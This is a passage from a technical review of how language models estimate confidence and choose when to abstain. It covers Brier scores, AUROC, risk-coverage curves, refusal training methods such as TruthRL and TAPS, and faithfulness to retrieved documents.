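The overconfident system has the worse Brier score but is far more useful for deciding what to withhold. A developer who had seen enough of its past answers could fix its calibration by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0, without changing the order of the answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that no strictly increasing rescaling of confidence changes the accuracy of the answers that remain after withholding. No rescaling can help the system that always reports 0.70, because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

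Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless regard ranking as less useful in deployment than calibration. They are right in the case of a person who reads "80% sure" beside a single answer, because that person has no other answers to compare it with. For abstention, the ranking determines which answers the system withholds first. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the cut-off in advance, since the overconfident system in the table would still give every answer under a rule of "answer only above 0.8".

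A model can be badly calibrated and still rank problems fairly well by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each before trying. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 0.5 every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because there were so few successes. The 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine it solved.

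If the model's confidence had been 0.103 for every problem, its Brier score would have improved enormously, to about 0.093, but its confidence would no longer have distinguished the problems it was more likely to solve. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so a better score doesn't by itself show better calibration, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns.

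The score is still helpful for comparing methods on the same answers. Zhou and colleagues report that for a small Llama model answering English questions without documents, asking once for an answer and a confidence gave a Brier score of 0.445. Agreement over 16 samples gave 0.127 and the top-two gap 0.104. For that model, repeated sampling was well worth its cost. (Irrelevant documents upset these estimates.)

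### How recent models compare

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Comparisons therefore come mostly from outside researchers.

For *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts no one could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The calibration error in the table below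 is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged across bands of answers with similar confidence.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
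| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than honest guessing. The ranking of the top models depends on the measure. The paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because of its Brier score, but GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower calibration error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus's Brier score partly by answering more questions correctly.

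The models also differed in how they handled questions they couldn't answer. GPT-5 Nano declined 18.7% of the time, while Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3.1 models almost never declined. Instead, they picked an option and stated a low probability, which a system could turn into an abstention by withholding the answer. Counting only refusals would therefore understate how often the Anthropic and Gemini models could tell they were likely to be wrong, since their stated confidence often showed it.

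The benchmark treats a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is reasonable if the model can't answer the question. But most refusals were on questions about words in books, and most of those were attributed to copyright. The benchmark therefore gives a model that declines to quote a novel because of copyright the same score as one that can't identify the word.

Models also differ in how well their stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Cacioli collected answers and confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is about chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.649. A model's overall AUROC can hide poor results in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.889 on applied and professional questions but only 0.485, about chance, on natural science, though its run covered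 only 981 questions.

A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it corrects its predecessor's confident errors or because it is less confident in the errors it still makes. Only the second change makes it better at flagging its remaining errors. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with high confidence, but it was almost as confident as Gemma 3 27B on those it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the 80 confident errors that Opus 4.1 had made, but its confidence on the rest was about eight points lower.

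Calibration remains uneven among later models, and a model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find. Across models from six developers, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. On a different task, labelling texts for social scientists, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found median calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.075 for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, the lowest of the 19 language models it tested.

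### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

A model should also abstain when a question has no answer, but high confidence may not mean that an answer exists. For example, a model asked for the budget of a Mars division that doesn't exist can write a fluent sentence to which it assigns high probability.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the usual confidence signals detect questions that are unanswerable or contain false premises. It used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 in three sizes, and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of them answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. Wagner then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input: token-based confidence in the answer and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A second dataset, CREPE, supplied 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises,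 all asked by Reddit users. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Signal | Is the answer right? (SelfAware) | Is the question answerable? (SelfAware) | Is the premise false? (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer | not tested | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
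| Wording of the question alone | not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right but a poor guide to whether the question had an answer. On Gemma, unanswerable questions got slightly higher confidence on average than answerable ones that the model got wrong, though the difference was within the margin of error. The hidden state held much more information about answerability, but the figures of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate how much, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in style and subject. A classifier that saw only the words of the question, with no language model, reached 0.87. CREPE is a fairer test because both kinds of question come from the same source. On CREPE, the probe's advantage is only moderate, and confidence in the answer is close to chance.

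A single confidence threshold therefore has to screen out both unanswerable questions and wrong answers, although confidence is suited to only one of these tasks. Wagner set two limits for Llama-3.1-8B: it could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the answerable ones it would get wrong. To meet both limits, a threshold on confidence alone had to be so strict that the system kept only 31% of the correct answers. Adding a second threshold, on the probe's score, raised that to 75%. Merging both signals into one trained score kept 81%, so using both signals helped whether or not each had its own threshold. The test contained just 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 5, 12 and 13 answers. They are imprecise, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Separate thresholds also show why the system abstained, so the user can decide whether to search for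 the answer or rethink the question.

Telling the model to look out for false premises was a poor substitute for the probe, because it made the model object more often without making it much better at spotting what deserved an objection. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of 120 false premises. With an instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions, in one case wrongly objecting that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When the probe decided which questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

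### Producing a refusal and judging that one is needed

Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. Kazei then found a direction in the model's hidden state that distinguished when it was about to refuse from when it was about to answer wrongly. Adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden state once, just before the first word of the reply, pushes the model towards refusing.

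On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the strongest push to its hidden state made every reply open like a refusal, usually with "As", but only 30% of the replies ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without the push, led to about the same share of refusals, which suggests that the push did little beyond setting the opening words.

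Gemma 2 2B also opened every reply with refusal words under the strongest push, and 87% of its replies ended as refusals. But that push was many times larger than the hidden state's normal size, large enough to disturb the model in other ways. With pushes no larger than the hidden state, 30% to 40% of replies ended as refusals.

The push's effect depended little on whether Qwen could answer a question correctly. Applied to 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, it again made every reply open like a refusal, yet 53% of the replies still gave the right answer. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. A grader that checked only for refusal phrases at the start of a reply would have recorded perfect abstention on the 30 wrongly answered questions, even though most of those replies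 still contained an answer.

Qwen's ordinary refusals aren't much evidence that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, either. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it got about two-thirds wrong and never refused. The model seems to have learned to refuse in response to a cue that is present in only some of the questions it can't answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered a similar share of the whole set correctly, but it refused 97.5% of the recent questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 37% for Qwen.

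## Coverage and risk: comparing systems that answer different shares of questions

Even if a confidence score ranks a model's answers well, someone has to choose the score below which the system does not answer. Systems with different cutoffs are hard to compare, because any system with a moderately useful confidence score can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

### The risk-coverage curve

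Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both terms come from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to make a prediction. C. K. Chow published early work on the problem in 1957 and 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out to describe which combinations of coverage and risk are achievable at all. They define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One, f, makes a prediction for an input x. The other, g, gives the probability that the system accepts that prediction, which in practice is usually 0 or 1. Then, averaging over all inputs:

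- coverage = average of g(x)
- risk = average of [loss × g(x)] / coverage

The loss here is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. From most to least confident, its answers are: right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong. The model can keep any number of answers, starting from the top of the list.

| Answers kept | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
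|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong answers given | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 0% | 25% | 17% | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| Correct answers withheld | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To avoid every error, this system has to stop after three answers and give up four of its seven correct ones, because a wrong answer ranks above those four. With a perfect ordering, it could have kept all seven. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use perfect ordering as a benchmark. Under it, risk stays at zero until coverage c reaches the model's accuracy a, and is 1 − a/c after that. Real systems fall short of this benchmark mainly because they rank some wrong answers above right ones, but also because some inputs are so ambiguous that no score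 could predict whether the answer will be right.

Even a good classifier may have to withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took trained image classifiers and, without changing them, withheld every prediction whose confidence fell below a threshold. One of the networks classified about 93.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. Reducing its error rate to 0.9% meant withholding about 21% of the images. Roughly 16 in every 100 images were therefore classified correctly but withheld, or nearly three correct answers lost for each error avoided. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers, a common and simple kind, there are data on which the system can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting everything.

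Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk across all levels of coverage. For the ten answers above it is 0.167, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ordering. The area is useful for ranking confidence methods, but few people deploy a system under the conditions it assumes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that it estimates the risk of a system whose coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely.

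Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. When ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1. They propose dividing the errors at each threshold by the number of all questions instead of the number answered, which reduces the ratio to 10 to 1. This changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of their six datasets. Someone who already knows that a product should answer about 70% of questions can use the risk at 70% coverage instead of either version of the area.

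### Why accuracy and hallucination rate can't settle it

Studies of refusal training mostly report accuracy or hallucination rate, each as a share of all questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show the trouble with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 10,000 questions, that gives:

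| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Abstentions | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 8% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |

The cautious model has the lower hallucination rate and the other has the higher accuracy, but neither score shows which is better at abstaining. The second model might also be 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer and hallucination rate counts it as a correct one, so both scores partly measure how much a model abstains. If the second model withheld half its answers at random, its hallucination rate would fall from 8% to 4%, but its risk would still be 10% because it would be no better at choosing which questions to answer.

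Real rankings have the same problem. On one version of the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%), but MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines almost everything, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%). GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. Models differ a good deal in how many questions they attempt. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

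Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing systems at matched coverage. A system with an adjustable threshold has a curve of risk against coverage, while a model trained to abstain by itself usually has only one point. They therefore set the adjustable system's threshold so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained model, then compare the two risks.

### Moving along a curve and changing the curve

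When a developer raises the confidence threshold for answering, the system moves along a fixed risk-coverage curve. How many correct answers it loses depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The curve itself can also change. A better confidence score lowers it without touching the model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered science exam questions, and the researchers ranked its answers first by average token probability and then by having the model check its own work. At 80% coverage, the error rate fell from 36.9% to 27.1%. With a ceiling of 10% on errors, coverage went from under 1% of the questions to 46%. (On a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, self-checking helped much less, and the total probability of the answer did better.)

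Training can improve or worsen the risk-coverage curve, because it also changes the answers, and a worse curve is easy to miss in before-and-after figures. Suppose a model answers every question with a risk of 40%, and after refusal training it answers 60% of questions with a risk of 25%. If a threshold on the original model would have given a risk of 20% at the same coverage, the training made the model worse at that coverage, even though the measured risk fell.

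### Splitting risk into answering and withholding

At a fixed coverage, a system can have lower risk because it produces fewer wrong answers or because it withholds the right ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following each question from the starting model to the finished system. Let N be the number of questions, c the coverage and r₀ the starting model's error rate with no abstentions. Training may fix some answers and break others, and abstention removes some of the starting model's errors, so:

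errors left = r₀N − (fixed − broken) − starting errors withheld

Dividing everything by cN, the number of questions answered, turns the left side into risk:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is (fixed − broken)/cN, the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered. G_dis, distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. The factor (1 − c)/c converts G_dis from a share of the (1 − c)N withheld questions to a share of the cN answered questions, because risk is measured as a share of answered questions.

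For example, suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A confidence threshold withholds 25 answers, 20 of them wrong, which reduces coverage to 75%. That leaves 20 errors among 75 answers, a risk of 26.7%. In the formula, r₀/c is 0.533, G_ans is 0 because the threshold doesn't change any answers, and G_dis is 20/25 = 0.8, so the risk is 0.533 − (1/3) × 0.8 = 0.267.

Now suppose someone trains the model instead. It corrects 8 wrong answers, gets 3 questions wrong that it originally got right, and abstains on 25 questions, including 20 that it originally got wrong.

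| | Now correct | Now wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally correct (60) | 52 | 3 | 5 |
| Originally wrong (40) | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Fifteen of the 75 answers are wrong, so risk is 20%. G_dis is still 0.8, and the whole improvement comes from G_ans, which is 5/75 = 0.067. The model did not get better at knowing when to abstain, although the fall in risk from 26.7% to 20% could suggest that it did if seen alone. In this example, training reduced risk as much as perfect selection could have. If the threshold had withheld 25 wrong answers and no correct ones, 15 of the 75 remaining answers would still have been wrong.

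The formula is an exact accounting, but it scores each abstention by the answer the starting model would have given. If the model learned the correct answer during training but still abstains, G_dis counts this as a good abstention, even though it is an over-refusal for the trained model. G_dis can therefore overrate a model that withholds answers it learned in training.

### What refusal training adds

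*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain. It rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. The model produces several replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Training therefore favours abstaining over a wrong answer when none of the replies is correct, and favours the correct answer over abstaining when one is.

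With retrieved documents in the prompt, TruthRL cut Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its share of correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model becoming better at recognizing questions it can't answer correctly. As evidence, they cite results on hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of these, while other methods mostly gave wrong answers.

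Their main score is accuracy minus hallucination rate, which has the problem described above. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.9 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, after R-Tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to express uncertainty), and −1.6 after TruthRL. The published rates imply that the R-Tuning model answered 24% of the questions with a risk of 51.9%, and the TruthRL model answered 49% with a risk of 51.5%. The TruthRL model gave about twice as many correct answers at almost the same risk. It scored lower only because slightly more than half of each model's answers were wrong, so answering more questions lowered the score.

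Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models of their own and compared them at matched coverage with the same starting models, untrained, plus a confidence threshold. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA (quiz questions) and PopQA (questions about often obscure people and things), without documents. The average distinguishing ability over the nine combinations was:

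| System | G_dis |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, token probability | 59.47% |
| Untrained model, P(True) | 74.84% |
| Untrained model, semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

TruthRL looks much better than a token-probability threshold at choosing what to withhold, but it has no advantage over a semantic-entropy threshold. Its remaining advantage is in answering ability. TruthRL's G_ans was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.07%, whereas a threshold gains nothing because it doesn't change the model's answers. This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues' finding that TruthRL models abstain sensibly on hard questions, but it suggests that an external check on the original model can decide when to abstain about as well.

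The untrained model had the lower risk in one combination, Qwen3-8B on PopQA, though the averages don't show it. The TruthRL version answered 20% of questions with a risk of 31.5%, while semantic entropy on the untrained model gave 28.5%. Training had improved the answers by only 1.19 points, and G_dis was about one point lower (88.96% against 90.00%). Small differences in what a system withholds affect risk more when it answers few questions, because they are multiplied by (1 − c)/c. At 20% coverage this factor is about 4, so the one-point loss in distinguishing ability added about four points of risk.

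### Training for accuracy first and selecting afterwards

If refusal training helps mostly by improving the answers, a developer could train for better answers directly and leave abstention to a separate check. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so the model learns to answer every question as well as it can. A confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold.

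Wei and colleagues had tried the same reward and found it inadequate. The Llama model they trained with it answered more questions correctly than the TruthRL version (36.7% against 31.0%, averaged over four question sets without documents), but it stopped abstaining and answered the other 63.3% wrongly. TAPS uses the reward despite this flaw because its second stage is meant to catch the errors.

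With a probe on the model's hidden state as the estimator, TAPS had a mean risk at matched coverage that was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. UCPO is a newer reinforcement learning method meant to prevent a model from drifting into one fixed behaviour. The two large margins are weaker evidence for TAPS than they appear, because R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse on average than the untrained models with semantic entropy. Accuracy training itself lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of estimator on the untrained model, by 3.55 points on average.

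The margin over TruthRL depends on one model. On Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason at length before answering, TAPS with the probe beat TruthRL in all nine comparisons, by 5.05 points on average. On the other two, it performed about as well as TruthRL, winning eight of eighteen comparisons with a mean risk 0.30 points higher. The language model that graded the answers disagreed with human graders on 9% of a sample of 300, nearly always by marking correct answers wrong. Its error rates were similar for each type of system, so it probably didn't favour TAPS, but the sample was too small to rule out a bias of a point or two.

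The clearer benefit of TAPS is that its operator can change coverage by changing the threshold, whereas a TruthRL model's coverage is fixed after training. The reward for abstaining should in principle determine that coverage, but when Zhang and colleagues trained versions with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the version rewarded for abstaining answered more questions (45.5%) than the version penalized for it (38.2%). At a reward of −1, where an abstention is penalized as much as an error, the models they tested answered nearly everything, and at −0.9 coverage dropped abruptly.

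Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a partial explanation. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the chance of answering approaches zero, the penalty's effect on training weakens at the same rate as the reward's. A model that would lose points by answering everything can then drift towards answering nothing, with little to stop it. Its average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so a developer watching the reward would see improvement. But the TruthRL models in the comparison still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, so this can't be the full explanation.

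Adding a threshold to a trained TruthRL model can make it withhold more answers but not fewer, because there is no answer to release when the model replies "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions and PopQA. It matched or sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS was better near the TruthRL model's original coverage. Refusal training might therefore still be useful to a developer who wants only a small number of very safe answers.

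### A learned policy and a learned selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, compares the same two approaches differently. Both started from Qwen3-14B, and each question came with a threshold for how sure the model should be before answering. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earned 0.15, a wrong one lost 0.85 and an abstention earned nothing. One approach used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or reply "IDK" under this scoring. The other left the model's answers unchanged and trained a selector, a lightly modified copy of the model, to predict whether each answer was correct. The baseline was the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on 500 separate questions.

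Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions with a risk of 14.5%, while the baseline answered 20.2% with a risk of 23.0%. These averages combine two different results. At 0.65, the baseline answered 40.2% of questions and the selector about 41%, but risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%, so the selector improved the risk-coverage curve. At 0.85, the baseline answered only two of 2,000 questions, both correctly, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a risk of 11.3%. Nearly all of the gain in average coverage came from this higher threshold.

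Reinforcement learning gave less clear results. The researchers varied how many replies they compared at once, how many thresholds the model trained on for each question, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes produced a gain distinguishable from chance over three training runs. One variant happened to answer 31.0% of questions on average, almost exactly the selector's share, and its risk was 25.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the selector trained on 2,000 questions and each policy on 504, but a policy took about two hours to train and a selector less than 40 minutes.

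The paper identifies one obstacle that follows from the reward. Training compares each reply's reward with the average of the others in its group. If every reply attempts an answer, they all receive the same penalty for answering, and the comparison cancels it out. The model can learn the penalty for a risky answer only from groups in which at least one reply abstains. TruthRL also compares replies within groups and did better, but its data, models and grader were different, so the two results don't conflict.

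Exact-match grading, which accepts only answers worded as on a preset list, also affected the results. A reviewer who rechecked 150 replies with help from ChatGPT found that the grader had wrongly marked 40 of them as errors. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

### How much coverage is worth

On NQ-Open, a harder set of questions drawn from web searches, the selector and the baseline each answered about a tenth of the questions. The selector's risk was 43.0%, compared with 63.6% for the baseline, so it was clearly better at matched coverage. Yet both scored worse under the study's own scoring than a system that never answered, because the scoring thresholds required at least 65% of answers to be right. A comparison at matched coverage can show which system answers better, but not whether either one should answer those questions.

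Choosing a coverage also requires weighing the harm of wrong answers against the benefit of correct ones. In the example of the two imaginary models, the one that answers 80% of 10,000 questions gives 6,705 more correct answers than the cautious one and 795 more wrong ones. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the extra answers are worth having unless a wrong answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a correct one does good. That trade is easy to accept when the question is about an acronym like PGGB, but not when it is about the capacity limit of a lift.

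Coverage also counts every question equally. Two systems could each answer half the questions with the same risk, but one might answer mostly questions that users could have answered themselves, and the other mostly questions that they couldn't. The second would be far more useful, but its curve wouldn't show that. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to use risk and coverage because it is often so hard to set a penalty for each error and each abstention. Their example was an autopilot that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver.

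## Robustness and context faithfulness: what a model does with retrieved documents

Most of the comparisons of coverage and risk so far used models that answered from memory. When a system also retrieves documents, whether the model should answer depends on both what the documents contain and what the model learned in training.

### Four cases

When a model is asked what year the small Portuguese town opened its railway station, the answer may be in what the model learned during training, in the retrieved documents, in both, or in neither.

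| | The documents give the year | The documents don't give the year |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the year** | Answer (both sources agree) | Answer from memory |
| **The model doesn't know the year** | Answer from the documents | Abstain |

A model is robust if it keeps a correct answer from memory when the retrieved documents are irrelevant. Suppose a model has learned that a station opened in 1887, but the search returns only a page about a bus timetable. A robust model still answers 1887, while a less robust one may abstain or give another date from the page.

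Context faithfulness means using the retrieved documents when they contain the answer. If the model doesn't know the year but has the museum's web page, which gives 1887, it should answer 1887. Guessing 1878 would be unfaithful, and abstaining would leave the page unused. Zhou and colleagues' denoising and context-use measures quantify robustness and context faithfulness.

### When a document contradicts a correct memory

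The table assumes that the documents are true. Suppose instead that the museum's page misprints the year as 1897, while the model correctly remembers 1887. If robustness includes resisting false documents, a robust model should answer 1887, whereas a model that is faithful to its context should answer 1897.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that a model should follow the document. One part of the test has about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions, each with a passage that a language model wrote to support a false answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes wood as magnetic, and the answer key accepts "Wood is magnetic" and rejects "Wood is buoyant". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but with the passages it chose the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time.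 People scored 95% on a sample of the questions with passages, so the passages made the expected answers clear.

Whether GPT-4o failed depends on its task. The prompt told models to use only the information in the context, so "Wood is buoyant" is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to correct a witness's statement when asked to summarise it. But for a pupil who asked why branches float, that answer would be much more useful than the one the test marks correct.

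Newer models behave in much the same way. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on 791 questions with both true and counterfactual contexts. Gemma 4 31B gave the expected answer to 85.5% of the questions with true contexts and 42.1% with counterfactual ones. It abstained on 13.3% of the counterfactual versions and gave some other answer to about 45%, probably often the true one from memory. The best model gave the expected answer to only 54.2% of the counterfactual versions.

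Making models more accurate may widen this gap. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that better factuality can make a model less faithful to its context. This is plausible, since a model that sticks more closely to true facts should be less likely to repeat false ones from its context.

Outside a multiple-choice test, a model can report that the two sources disagree instead of silently choosing one. Another part of FaithEval supplies documents that contradict each other, such as one that names the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and one that names it as William Shakespeare. The right reply is to report the conflict. Models in the GPT-4 series did so 89% of the time on average, and Microsoft's Phi-3 models about 6% of the time. Such a reply would also suit the misprinted museum page, where the model could give the page's date and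 add that it has a different one from memory.

### Whether the model may use its memory

The right reply can also change when no document is false, because some systems forbid the model to answer from memory.

| Situation | Memory allowed | Documents only |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | Answer | Answer |
| Only the model's memory contains it | Answer | Abstain |
| Neither contains it | Abstain | Abstain |
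| A false document contradicts a correct memory | Answer from memory or report the conflict | Give the document's answer |

Legal work is one setting where a model should answer only from the documents it is given. *Thomson* (2026) includes FaithEval among its tests because lawyers need a model to abstain when the case materials are incomplete. Someone curious about a railway station just wants the year, whatever the source, but a lawyer who asks what a file shows about a date needs to know if the file doesn't give one, even if the model could supply it from elsewhere.

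Zhang, Peng and colleagues apply the documents-only rule strictly. They pair each question with two nearly identical contexts, only one of which contains the answer. If a model answers correctly when given the other context, they count it as an error and call it internal knowledge leakage. Every model they tested did this to some extent, and in most model families the larger models did it more. A larger model can therefore score worse on this test because it knows more. Many of the same replies would have counted as evidence of robustness if the rules had allowed models to answer from memory.

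Restricting a model to its documents can also make it decline many answerable questions. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave six open models questions about the video game Minecraft, each with the top-ranked passage from a search. With the documents-only prompt from Muhamed and colleagues' *RefusalBench*, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The search had found the passage behind the question just 46% of the time, so the extra refusals came largely from the models following the documents-only prompt, rather than from bad judgement.

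Even a narrower instruction can lower accuracy slightly. Ming and colleagues tested models on ordinary documents that didn't contradict each other. Telling the models to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### Related documents that lack the answer

A search system returns the closest passages it can find, whether or not they contain the answer. The model therefore often gets documents that cover the right people and events but lack the crucial fact. These are harder to handle than plainly irrelevant documents.

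*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer from the documents. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. On 115 deliberately difficult examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels 93% of the time.

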